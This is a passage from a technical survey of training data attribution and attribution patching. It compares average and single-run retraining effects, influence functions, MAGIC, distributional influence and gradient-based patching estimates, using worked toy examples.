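The favourable results on training data mostly come from removing random examples from a large dataset, where each example has a small effect. Many practical deletions target a specific group, such as every document from one publisher or every example of one kind of question, and may remove all the examples that could substitute for one another. To test whether adding up scores is accurate enough for these deletions, an evaluator can delete a few such groups, retrain the model, and compare the measured losses with the summed scores.

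## Explaining one trained model or the training procedure

Training is partly random, so researchers usually measure the effect of a deletion by averaging over several retrained models. But the average describes the training procedure, and people who ask why a model gave a particular answer usually mean one specific model.

Attribution scores can estimate at least four target quantities:

| Target quantity | What stays fixed | What changes |
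|---|---|---|
| Average retraining effect | The training procedure | The training data, with a new random seed for each run |
| Single-run effect | The procedure, initial weights and data order of one run | The training data |
| Further-training sensitivity | The finished weights, as a starting point | The data used for some additional training |
| Fixed-model response | The finished weights | The input or the activations |

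### Two models that disagree

Suppose that two classifiers train on the same photographs with the same code but different random seeds. Given a picture of a wolf, the seed 1 model answers "dog" with a margin of 2, and the seed 2 model answers "wolf", which is a margin of −2 for "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that these are the only two seeds and that they are equally likely. The margins after retraining without one photograph are:

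| Photograph removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Husky | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Collie | 1 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Terrier | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Which scores should differ between the two models?

The average retraining effects should be the same for both models. Removing the husky or the collie lowers the mean margin by 1, and removing the terrier leaves it unchanged, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. These scores depend only on the data and the procedure, which the two models share, so they can't explain the disagreement.

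The single-run effects should differ. The husky's score is 3 for seed 1 and −1 for seed 2, the terrier's is 4 and −4, and only the collie's is the same for both, at 1. No photograph alone caused the disagreement, since both models trained on all of them. But the husky was necessary for the disagreement, because both models output "wolf" without it.

Further-training sensitivities and fixed-model responses can also differ, because the two models have different weights. When classifying a photo of a wolf, one model might rely on the ears and the other on the snow in the background. An evaluator can compare their input scores pixel by pixel, but not their component scores filter by filter, because the twelfth filter may do quite different things in the two models.

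*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) finds that noise from the initial weights and the composition of batches often hides the influence of a single training example. It recommends trusting attribution scores only when an example influences the query consistently despite this noise, as the collie does. Such examples were rare in the paper's experiments. This advice is sensible for average effects, but it would exclude the terrier, which has the largest effect on both individual models.

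### Reducible and irreducible error

Ilyas and Engstrom explain the problem by splitting a method's squared error into two parts. Let f(w) be the output for the query after training on dataset w, and let f̂(w) be the method's prediction. Averaged over training randomness, the error is

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The formula follows from adding and subtracting E[f(w)] inside the square. The cross term disappears because the prediction is the same for every seed and f(w) − E[f(w)] averages to zero.

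The squared difference between the prediction and the mean output is the *reducible error*, which a better method can lower to zero. The variance of the output between runs is the *irreducible error*, which is the same for every method. In the wolf example, a method that predicts 0.5 for the full dataset has a reducible error of 0.25 and an irreducible error of 4. A method that predicts the mean, 0, would still be wrong by 2 for each model.

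Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that standard methods can answer questions about a learning algorithm but not about an individual model. Their *single-model* setting fixes the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness. The output then depends only on the data, so the irreducible error is zero.

The argument is convincing if the question is how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. Further-training sensitivity and fixed-model response also concern one specific model and don't require the original seed, but they measure different things.

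Even with a fixed seed, "the same run without this example" can mean more than one thing. The example's place in its batch could stay empty, or the next example could fill it. Filling it would shift every later batch, which could bring back much of the noise that fixing the seed was meant to remove. Ilyas and Engstrom leave the place empty by giving the example a weight of zero.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, also needs smooth training. A simple way to achieve this is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial weights. As they acknowledge, the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those early steps.

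Fixing the seed also changes which methods score well. For seed 1, the effects of the husky, collie and terrier are 3, 1 and 4. A method that predicts average effects perfectly would give 1, 1 and 0, ranking the terrier last although it has the largest effect for this seed. MAGIC came close to perfect in the single-model tests, and existing methods may have scored low partly because they target average effects instead of the effects on one trained model.

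### Averaging over seeds

Researchers who care about average behaviour can still use single-model scores. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over many seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average. For the husky, this is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Single-model attribution is harder in the sense that single-model effects can't be recovered from their average. An average of 1 fits both the husky's effects of 3 and −1 and the collie's effects of 1 and 1.

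The guarantee applies only to perfect methods, because averaging doesn't remove errors that have the same direction for every seed. Averaging can also require many seeds. The terrier's effect is 4 or −4, so an average over 16 randomly drawn seeds has a standard error of 1, which is as large as the husky's true average effect.

Fixed seeds can still make average effects easier to measure. Removing the collie lowers the margin by 1 when both runs use the same seed. If the seeds differ, the apparent drop is 5 or −3, depending on which seed the evaluator uses for the full dataset. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used 50 paired seeds to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 used to train GPT-2 small. The paper's method, also called LoRIF, compresses gradients to make influence functions practical for large models. Its scores had an average Spearman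 correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores gradients less compactly.

### Changes in the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the randomness deserves study in its own right. They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. Their aim is to predict how removing an example changes this distribution, or the distribution of outputs for a query. The size of the change is the example's *distributional influence*, which evaluators can measure in several ways:

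- Mean influence is the change in the average output.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The husky and the collie have the same mean influence, but removing the husky lowers the variance from 4 to 0, while removing the collie leaves it at 4. The husky's Wasserstein influence is √5 (about 2.24), and the collie's is 1.

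The terrier scores zero on all three because removing it only swaps which seed produces 2 and which produces −2. But the removal changes each model's margin by 4. The distribution therefore contains more information than the mean but still doesn't show how the removal affects a particular model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found differences of this kind in a small regression problem, where one example had the largest mean influence and another had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, their method also found examples whose removal would reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

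One way to avoid retraining for every deleted example is to train several models on the full dataset, estimate how each model's output would change without the example, and compare the original outputs with the estimated ones. The estimates can come from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step, or from influence functions, which need only the finished model.

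They also prove that the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof covers runs that settle in a local minimum, under conditions on the loss and step sizes. It allows many minima, whereas the usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a single best set of weights, which is unrealistic for neural networks. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training.

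Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the LDS as a test of mean influence. They propose a *distributional LDS* that can use variance or Wasserstein influence instead, and their preliminary results show that this changes how training examples rank. They also describe leave-one-out tests as noisy rather than broken, so a poor correlation on such a test doesn't prove that a method estimates the effect badly.

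Bayesian methods also consider more than the mean, but their distributions don't always come from repeated training. Tailor and colleagues base their scores on the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They compute it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates the network, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that outputs would vary more between seeds. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models.

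### Further training of a finished model

Someone who downloads a model often has only its final weights and can't rerun the original training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution then has to measure how sensitive the model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed to the model, which is what retraining measures. Measuring sensitivity still requires access to the training data.

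They propose further training as the standard for measuring sensitivity:

1. Start from the finished model, continue training on the full dataset, and record the loss on the query.
2. Return to the finished model, continue training for the same length of time without one example, and record the loss again.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second.
4. Repeat with different random data orders and average the differences.

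The comparison with the full dataset is necessary because most models haven't fully converged, so further training changes them even when no example is left out. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.50 now, 0.44 after further training on everything, and 0.47 after further training without the example. Leaving out the example raised the loss by 0.03, from 0.44 to 0.47. Comparing 0.47 with the current loss of 0.50 would wrongly suggest that leaving it out helped.

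In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced the full-dataset result with the average result over all the left-out examples, because the original version left a bias on some datasets. They tested eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 (film-review sentences). They left out 50 or 100 examples per dataset, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. They compared scores with measured sensitivities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are exactly proportional.

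The simplest methods compare the gradients of the training example and the query. Their similarities were among the highest at first but fell as further training continued. Influence functions, which also account for the curvature of the loss, gave steadier similarities but never reached the same peak. All the similarities were much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. Averaging over more random orders improved the agreement, mostly within the first 10 or 20 orders.

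A simple model suggests why the length of training matters. Suppose the finished model is at a minimum of the loss, the curvature in some direction is h, and the left-out example's gradient in that direction is g. After T steps with learning rate η, leaving out the example has moved the weights in that direction by

(g/h) × [1 − (1 − ηh)^T].

This is approximately ηTg when T is small, so curvature has no effect and a gradient comparison works well. As T grows, the movement approaches g/h, which is what an influence function predicts. With g = 1 and η = 0.1, the movements in two directions with different curvature are:

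| Further training | Strong curvature, h = 1 | Weak curvature, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 100 |

After 100 steps, neither approximation is accurate. Wei and colleagues likewise suggest that influence functions may be better over longer distances without being especially good at any point. They leave open how much further training is right, so an evaluator can change the ranking of methods by choosing when to stop. They also note that influence functions usually outperform simpler gradient methods on tests based on retraining, but this result does not hold for short further training.

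Sensitivity can also miss a large contribution. If the model already fits an example perfectly, the example's gradient is zero, and leaving it out of further training has no effect at first, even if the model learned an important fact from it. Further training is therefore a poor way for a publisher to measure how much its documents contributed to a model.

### One extra step

Even this kind of further training takes too much computation for very large models. For OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, two language models with public training data, Li and colleagues use a test that takes less computation, called the *tail-patch score*. They take the top-scored examples for a query (eight for OLMo-3-7B), train the model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the query's text rises. The test measures sensitivity to extra training on the examples, whereas Wei and colleagues measure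 sensitivity to their absence.

On GPT-2 small, where retraining was feasible, methods with a higher LDS generally had a higher tail-patch score. The main exception was RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts and doesn't use gradients. Li and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch score can be used in place of the LDS on large models.

The agreement is useful evidence, but it covers one small model and mostly gradient-based methods. A single training step raises the query's probability most when the examples' gradients point in the same direction as the query's. Gradient methods select such examples, so the test may favour these methods over others that work differently. Li and colleagues also tuned the learning rate by hand, and the step size affects the score.

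### Scores from untrained networks

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attribution scores from untrained networks with random weights. They tested four methods on a logistic regression model, a small network for MNIST digits, and a ResNet-9 that distinguishes cats from dogs. They used the LDS to compare the scores with the outputs of trained models, and also checked whether the scores could be used to find deliberately mislabelled examples.

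TRAK clearly beat chance on both tests and improved when averaged over more untrained networks. Influence functions and TracIn, which compares gradients, also beat chance but were weaker. Representer point selection, which compares the features of examples, performed close to chance.

The results were similar for language models. TRAK scores computed from a pretrained GPT-2, before it was fine-tuned on WikiText-2, had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores computed afterwards. An LDS of this size therefore doesn't require the fine-tuned model, though the gap is too small to show that the earlier model is better for attribution. The two sets of scores were also about equally useful for choosing a subset of the training data.

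An untrained network can't be used to find out what another network learned, but its gradients depend on the training examples, their labels and the architecture. If two photographs have similar gradients, training on one will probably affect the output for the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's gradients contain useful information about which direction reduces the loss.

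In their other experiments, the substitute model's architecture strongly affected the LDS. With a ResNet-9 as the target, TRAK scores from another ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.32. Scores from a smaller version with 1.5% as many parameters reached 0.21, while those from the larger ResNet-18 reached 0.10. Training the substitute models to imitate the target brought their outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the LDS.

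An attribution method that uses an untrained network can legitimately get a good LDS when the target is the average effect of retraining. That average depends on the data and the training procedure, so a method can predict it without examining any particular trained model. Tomsett and colleagues found that an edge detector did well on a deletion test, which is a more serious problem because that test was supposed to evaluate explanations of one trained network.

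But the result limits what a good LDS can show about an individual model. Scores from an unrelated, untrained network would be the same for both wolf classifiers, so they couldn't explain why the classifiers disagree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the LDS doesn't evaluate attribution for one specific trained model and call for a metric that does.

An evaluator could use untrained networks as a baseline to check how much the trained weights add. The evaluator could also swap scores between models trained with different seeds to test whether the scores are specific to one model. If scores from the seed 1 model predict that model's single-run effects no better than scores from the seed 2 model do, the seed 1 scores contain little information specific to seed 1.

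### Where each test belongs

| Target quantity | Tests |
|---|---|
| Average retraining effect | LDS averaged over seeds, leave-one-out retraining averaged over seeds, brittleness test, remove-and-retrain |
| Single-run effect | LDS or leave-one-out retraining with all randomness fixed |
| Further-training sensitivity | Further training without an example, tail-patch score, prune and fine-tune |
| Fixed-model response | Deletion and insertion curves, ablation and circuit tests, datamodeling scores for sentences and components |

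Some tests fit their row only loosely. The brittleness test often uses a single new training run per deletion instead of an average. Pruning changes the model itself before further training begins. Remove-and-retrain measures new models, although the scores it checks usually describe how a finished model responds to its input.

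## Checking gradient estimates against exact interventions

Exact interventions often take too much compute to run on every unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one takes a separate forward pass. Gradient methods estimate all the effects from a few passes. Researchers check these estimates by measuring some of the effects exactly.

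### Extrapolating from a slope

Let M(a) be the output as a function of some quantity a, such as the brightness of a pixel, and let the intervention change a by δ. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)·δ + ½·M″(a)·δ² + remainder.

The left side is the exact effect. Gradient methods keep only M′(a)·δ, which would be the effect if the output kept changing at its current rate.

If M(a) = a² and a = 1, an intervention that sets a to 0 has δ = −1 and changes the output by −1, from 1 to 0. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is −2, twice the true effect. The second derivative is also 2, so adding the second-order term, ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, gives the exact change of −1.

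An estimate can be wrong because the method computed the wrong slope (*gradient error*) or because the output doesn't change at a constant rate over the whole intervention (*extrapolation error*). The example has only extrapolation error. A faulty method that computed a slope of 1 would also give −1 because its two errors would cancel, so a match on one unit doesn't show that the gradient is right.

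| | What changes | Exact intervention | First-order estimate of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A feature, from its value to a baseline | Occlusion | Gradient × (baseline − feature) |
| Training data | An example's weight, from 1 to 0 | Deletion and retraining | −1 × derivative of the output with respect to the weight |
| Components | An activation, from its clean to its contrasting value | Activation patching | Gradient × change in activation |

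With a baseline of zero, the estimate for inputs is gradient × input with the sign reversed.

Backpropagation computes the gradients for pixels and activations almost exactly, so nearly all the error in those two rows comes from extrapolation. Computing the derivative for training data requires differentiating through the whole training run. Most methods only approximate this derivative, which adds gradient error.

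### Saturated inputs

Gradient estimates are unreliable when the output has levelled off, or *saturated*. Suppose a classifier's output is min(x, 1), where x is the amount of evidence in one region of an image. If x = 2, occluding the region sets x to 0 and lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives a score of 0. Adding the second-order term doesn't change the score, because the second derivative there is also zero.

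Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope over many points between the baseline and the input. Here the slope is 1 on the lower half of the path and 0 on the upper half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true effect. For a single feature, this works for any smooth curve if the path has enough points.

With several features, integrated gradients usually move all of them from the baseline together. Suppose the output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both features are 1. They are then redundant, like units a and b in the toy example:

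| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlude one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both features moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, one feature moving at a time | 0 | 0 |

Gradient × input matches single occlusion exactly here, but it also predicts that occluding both features will have no effect, when the output drops by 1. Integrated gradients give the correct total but disagree with single occlusion because they assign each feature its average marginal effect, 0.5, so the disagreement is not a numerical error. Integrating the gradient while changing only one feature would match single occlusion, but each feature would need its own series of backward passes, whereas occluding it takes only one forward pass.

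### Influence functions and retraining

An influence function treats the trained weights θ as the minimum of the average loss over N examples. If one example's weight in that average changes slightly, the minimum moves, and the curvature of the loss determines how far. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. Extrapolating from a slight change to a complete deletion, the predicted change in a query's output m is

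(1/N) · ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the deleted example's loss and ∇m is the gradient of the query's output.

In the simplest case, the model is one number fitted to N values by least squares, so it equals their mean. Nine zeros and a ten have a mean of 1. Deleting the ten lowers the mean to 0, a change of −1, but the influence function predicts (1 − 10)/10 = −0.9. In general, when an evaluator deletes k of the N values, the predicted change is (1 − k/N) times the true change. It is 1% too small for a 1% deletion and half the true size for a 50% deletion. But this factor is the same for all subsets of the same size, so the LDS is a perfect 1 at every deletion size and doesn't reveal the error.

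Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017, but researchers soon disputed the results for neural networks. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute. Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining and depended on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of query. Epifano and colleagues later attributed part of the disagreement to the design of the evaluation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues attributed much of it to random variation between training runs.

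In 2022, Bae and colleagues separated several causes of the mismatch, including that training often stops before it reaches a minimum and that *damping*, a constant researchers add to H to make it easier to invert, changes the estimate. They concluded that practical influence functions come closer to estimating a *proximal* objective, which roughly changes how much one example counts while penalising movement away from the trained weights and the model's existing predictions. An estimate can therefore predict this more restricted change well even if it predicts retraining poorly. The restricted change resembles the further-training sensitivity that Wei and colleagues measure.

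This left open whether a better approximation of H would improve predictions of retraining at all. Hong and colleagues tested it on networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and used about 5,000 retrainings per setting to measure the LDS at a subset fraction of 0.5. They then simplified the Hessian in four steps:

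1. The *generalised Gauss–Newton* matrix (GGN) drops the curvature that comes from the network's own non-linearity.
2. The block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between layers.
3. EK-FAC builds each layer's block from two small matrices, then measures the curvature again along the resulting directions.
4. K-FAC skips that second measurement.

More accurate curvature generally went with a higher LDS. But the steps that added most of the error in H were often not the ones that lowered the LDS most, as the results for an eight-layer network show:

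| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| GGN to block-diagonal | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

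After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the first step accounted for under 4% of the curvature error and over 70% of the lost LDS. Checking how well a method inverts H therefore can't replace comparing its predictions with the results of retraining. The networks were tiny, so the shares may differ for larger models, but the overall pattern is consistent with the large gains that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues got from a more accurate solver.

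### Differentiating through training

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, removes the gradient error. It doesn't assume that training finds a minimum, and instead differentiates the query's output through every training step that actually took place. An algorithm called REPLAY does this backwards:

1. Compute how the query's output depends on the final weights.
2. Load the weights and the batch of examples from the last training step.
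3. Compute how much each example in that batch affected the output through that step.
4. Compute how the output depends on the weights before that step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier step, and add up each example's contributions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0 and is also its output. Each training step moves θ halfway to the value of one example. The first step uses example A, with value 2, and moves θ to 1. The second uses example B, with value 4, and moves θ to 2.5. Working backwards through training, the derivative of the output with respect to B's weight is 1.5, the size of the last move. The last step halves any earlier change to θ, so the derivative with respect to A's weight is half of A's original move of 1, or 0.5.

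Deleting A gives θ = 2 and deleting B gives θ = 1, exactly as the derivatives predict. Deleting both returns θ to 0, a change of −2.5, but the derivatives add up to a predicted change of only −2. The gradient is exact, so the difference is extrapolation error, which here comes from the interaction between A and B.

Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so REPLAY keeps only some of them and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, its memory use grows with log T and it runs about T + T log T steps in total. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took MAGIC 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the compute they need stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass through training for each one.

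MAGIC's correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 were for random deletions of 1% of the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested deletions of up to 20%, and the correlation fell as the deletions grew. The gradient is exact and the fixed seed rules out retraining noise, so this decline measures extrapolation error.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, remeasured MAGIC over ten seeds of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and found an LDS of 0.91 for 1% deletions and 0.78 for 5% deletions. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 for both deletion sizes. Each fine-tuning run started from the same pretrained weights, which may have kept the output closer to linear in the data. So a near-perfect score for small deletions in one setting doesn't guarantee a good score for slightly larger deletions in another.

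The aim of Chen and colleagues was to make MAGIC cheaper when there are many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass through training can return the scores for any weighted mixture of queries. They measure a limited number of mixtures and approximate each query's scores as a combination of the results, using one extra forward computation per mixture. They offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE aims to reproduce the full table of scores, and SPELL aims for a high LDS. For 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their results were:

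| Method | Backward passes through training | Relative error in the scores | LDS, 1% deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

With 100 passes, MAGE reproduces the scores far more accurately than SPELL but still has a lower LDS. This can happen because the relative error gives most weight to queries with large scores, while the LDS counts every query equally. Suppose one query's score vector has length 10 and another's has length 1. An estimate that gets the first exactly right and replaces the second with zeros has a relative error of only about 0.10, but it predicts nothing about the second query.

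SPELL did better than the other computationally feasible ways of choosing mixtures once there was at least one pass for every five queries. It still performs much worse than MAGIC, and it takes a lot of compute. Each pass uses as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 passes use as much as 150 to 250 runs.

### Attribution patching and activation patching

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and compared the estimates with exact patching on the docstring task. Agreement was weak (R² = 0.27).

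The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates and the true effects varied by nearly the same amount. The low slope therefore reflects scatter more than a consistent overestimate. Syed and colleagues have better evidence from individual edges. When they moved the activation of an outlying edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect rose quickly and then levelled off, so a straight line from the clean value overestimated it.

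The same estimates also worked well for finding circuits. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scored edges and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found for three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the estimates recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching, although ACDC did better on one task. A method can recover a circuit even if it gets many effect sizes wrong, because it only has to rank the circuit's edges above the rest. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier circuits are imperfect references.

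The choice of output can make a first-order estimate useless. Researchers often use the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, to measure how far a patched model's predictions have moved. In the clean run it is at its minimum, so every gradient and every attribution score is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used outputs such as the logit difference.

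Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects but small estimates. They found two common causes.

One is saturation in attention. A head converts its match scores into attention weights with the *softmax* function, which is nearly flat when one position already gets almost all the weight. The gradient is then close to zero, even though a patch can move attention to a different position. The corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

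The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates, so that cancellation through any one layer can't cause the component to be missed. This takes one backward pass per layer. In one missed neuron that it recovered, the direct effect was 12 times the total effect.

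Kramár and colleagues patch components exactly, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects, which reveals any whose effects the gradient overestimated. To look for important components that the gradient missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to bound the effects they haven't found.

### Adding the second-order term

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates the next term of the Taylor series. For an activation vector, this term is ½δᵀHδ, where H now contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Two backward passes give the *Hessian-vector product* Hδ without building H.

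Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the gradient estimate with this local curvature gave errors of over 750%, worse than no correction. They argue that AtP\* is incomplete because it deals only with local effects. But they didn't include AtP\* in their comparison, and it recomputes attention exactly, which isn't the same as correcting with a neuron's local curvature, so their criticism remains untested.

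They report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
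| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On Pythia-410M, the second-order term made the estimate much worse. The function M(a) = a⁵ shows how this can happen. Moving a from 1 to 0 changes the output by −1. The first-order estimate is −5, and the second-order term adds 10, giving +5, which has the wrong sign. Splitting the move into five equal steps and applying the second-order formula to each gives −0.85. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

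With enough steps, both the stepwise correction and integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect, so their errors of about 40% on factual recall are surprising. The output may change too abruptly for so few steps to approximate well, or something other than the Taylor approximation may be wrong. Rerunning the test with many more steps would help distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and Wang also propose a *reliability score*, |δᵀHδ| / (2|first-order estimate|), which predicts the relative error of the first-order estimate. For a², the score is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, and the estimate of −2 is off by half its own size. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with relative errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score doesn't solve the problem of saturation. In the min(x, 1) example, the first- and second-order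 terms are both zero, so the correction doesn't change the estimate.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th, closer to its exact-patching rank.

The saving in computation is less clear. Calculating the reliability score for a component requires the same Hessian-vector product that corrects it. Zhang and Wang also count at least two backward passes per head for the correction and ten for integrated gradients, whereas exact patching needs one forward pass per head. By that count, exact patching takes less computation for a single head, and it has no approximation error. The second-order analysis is more useful for explaining why gradients fail than for replacing patching.

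Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patching to correct the gradient estimates. Within one prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a representative sample exactly, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the components it didn't patch. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

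The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were also unreliable. For average effects over many prompts, they cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers often verify only the top-ranked components, and the errors they find there may not be representative of the errors in the other estimates. To measure a method's overall accuracy, an evaluator should also patch a random sample of components and exclude any measurements used to correct the estimates.

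### Exact agreement, different answers

Close agreement with an exact intervention shows that the numerical approximation works. It doesn't show that the evaluator chose the right intervention. Take the activation h from the ablation example, which is 7 for a plural subject and which later layers turn into an output of 2(h − 6). The output is linear in h, so the gradient estimate is exact for any replacement value:

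| Replacement for h | Change in h | Gradient estimate | Exact change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −7 | −14 | −14 |
| Mean, 6 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Counterfactual, 5 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

The component's measured importance varies by a factor of seven across the rows. The gradient estimate matches the exact intervention perfectly in every row, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one row over another.

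The same is true of real models. On GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B, Zhang and Wang's correction generally removed about 78% to 90% of the error, whether the replacement values came from a random token, another prompt or zeros. This is good evidence that the correction is robust, but because it works similarly well with all three kinds of replacement, the result doesn't show which one to choose. Zhang, Zheng and Wang likewise note that patching measures effects relative to a chosen intervention and output.

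The same limit applies to gradient estimates of the effect of a black patch. It also applies to MAGIC, because accurate predictions for a single seed don't show that a single seed is the right target.

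## Training-data rankings that change with the metric

MAGIC differentiates through every training step. SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, approximates the same calculation from a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions (using the EK-FAC approximation), TRAK, TracIn and RepSim on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling.

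With scores from a single model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When scores were combined from ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. But in the brittleness test on CIFAR-10, deleting SOURCE's top-scored examples flipped more predictions than deleting those of any baseline.

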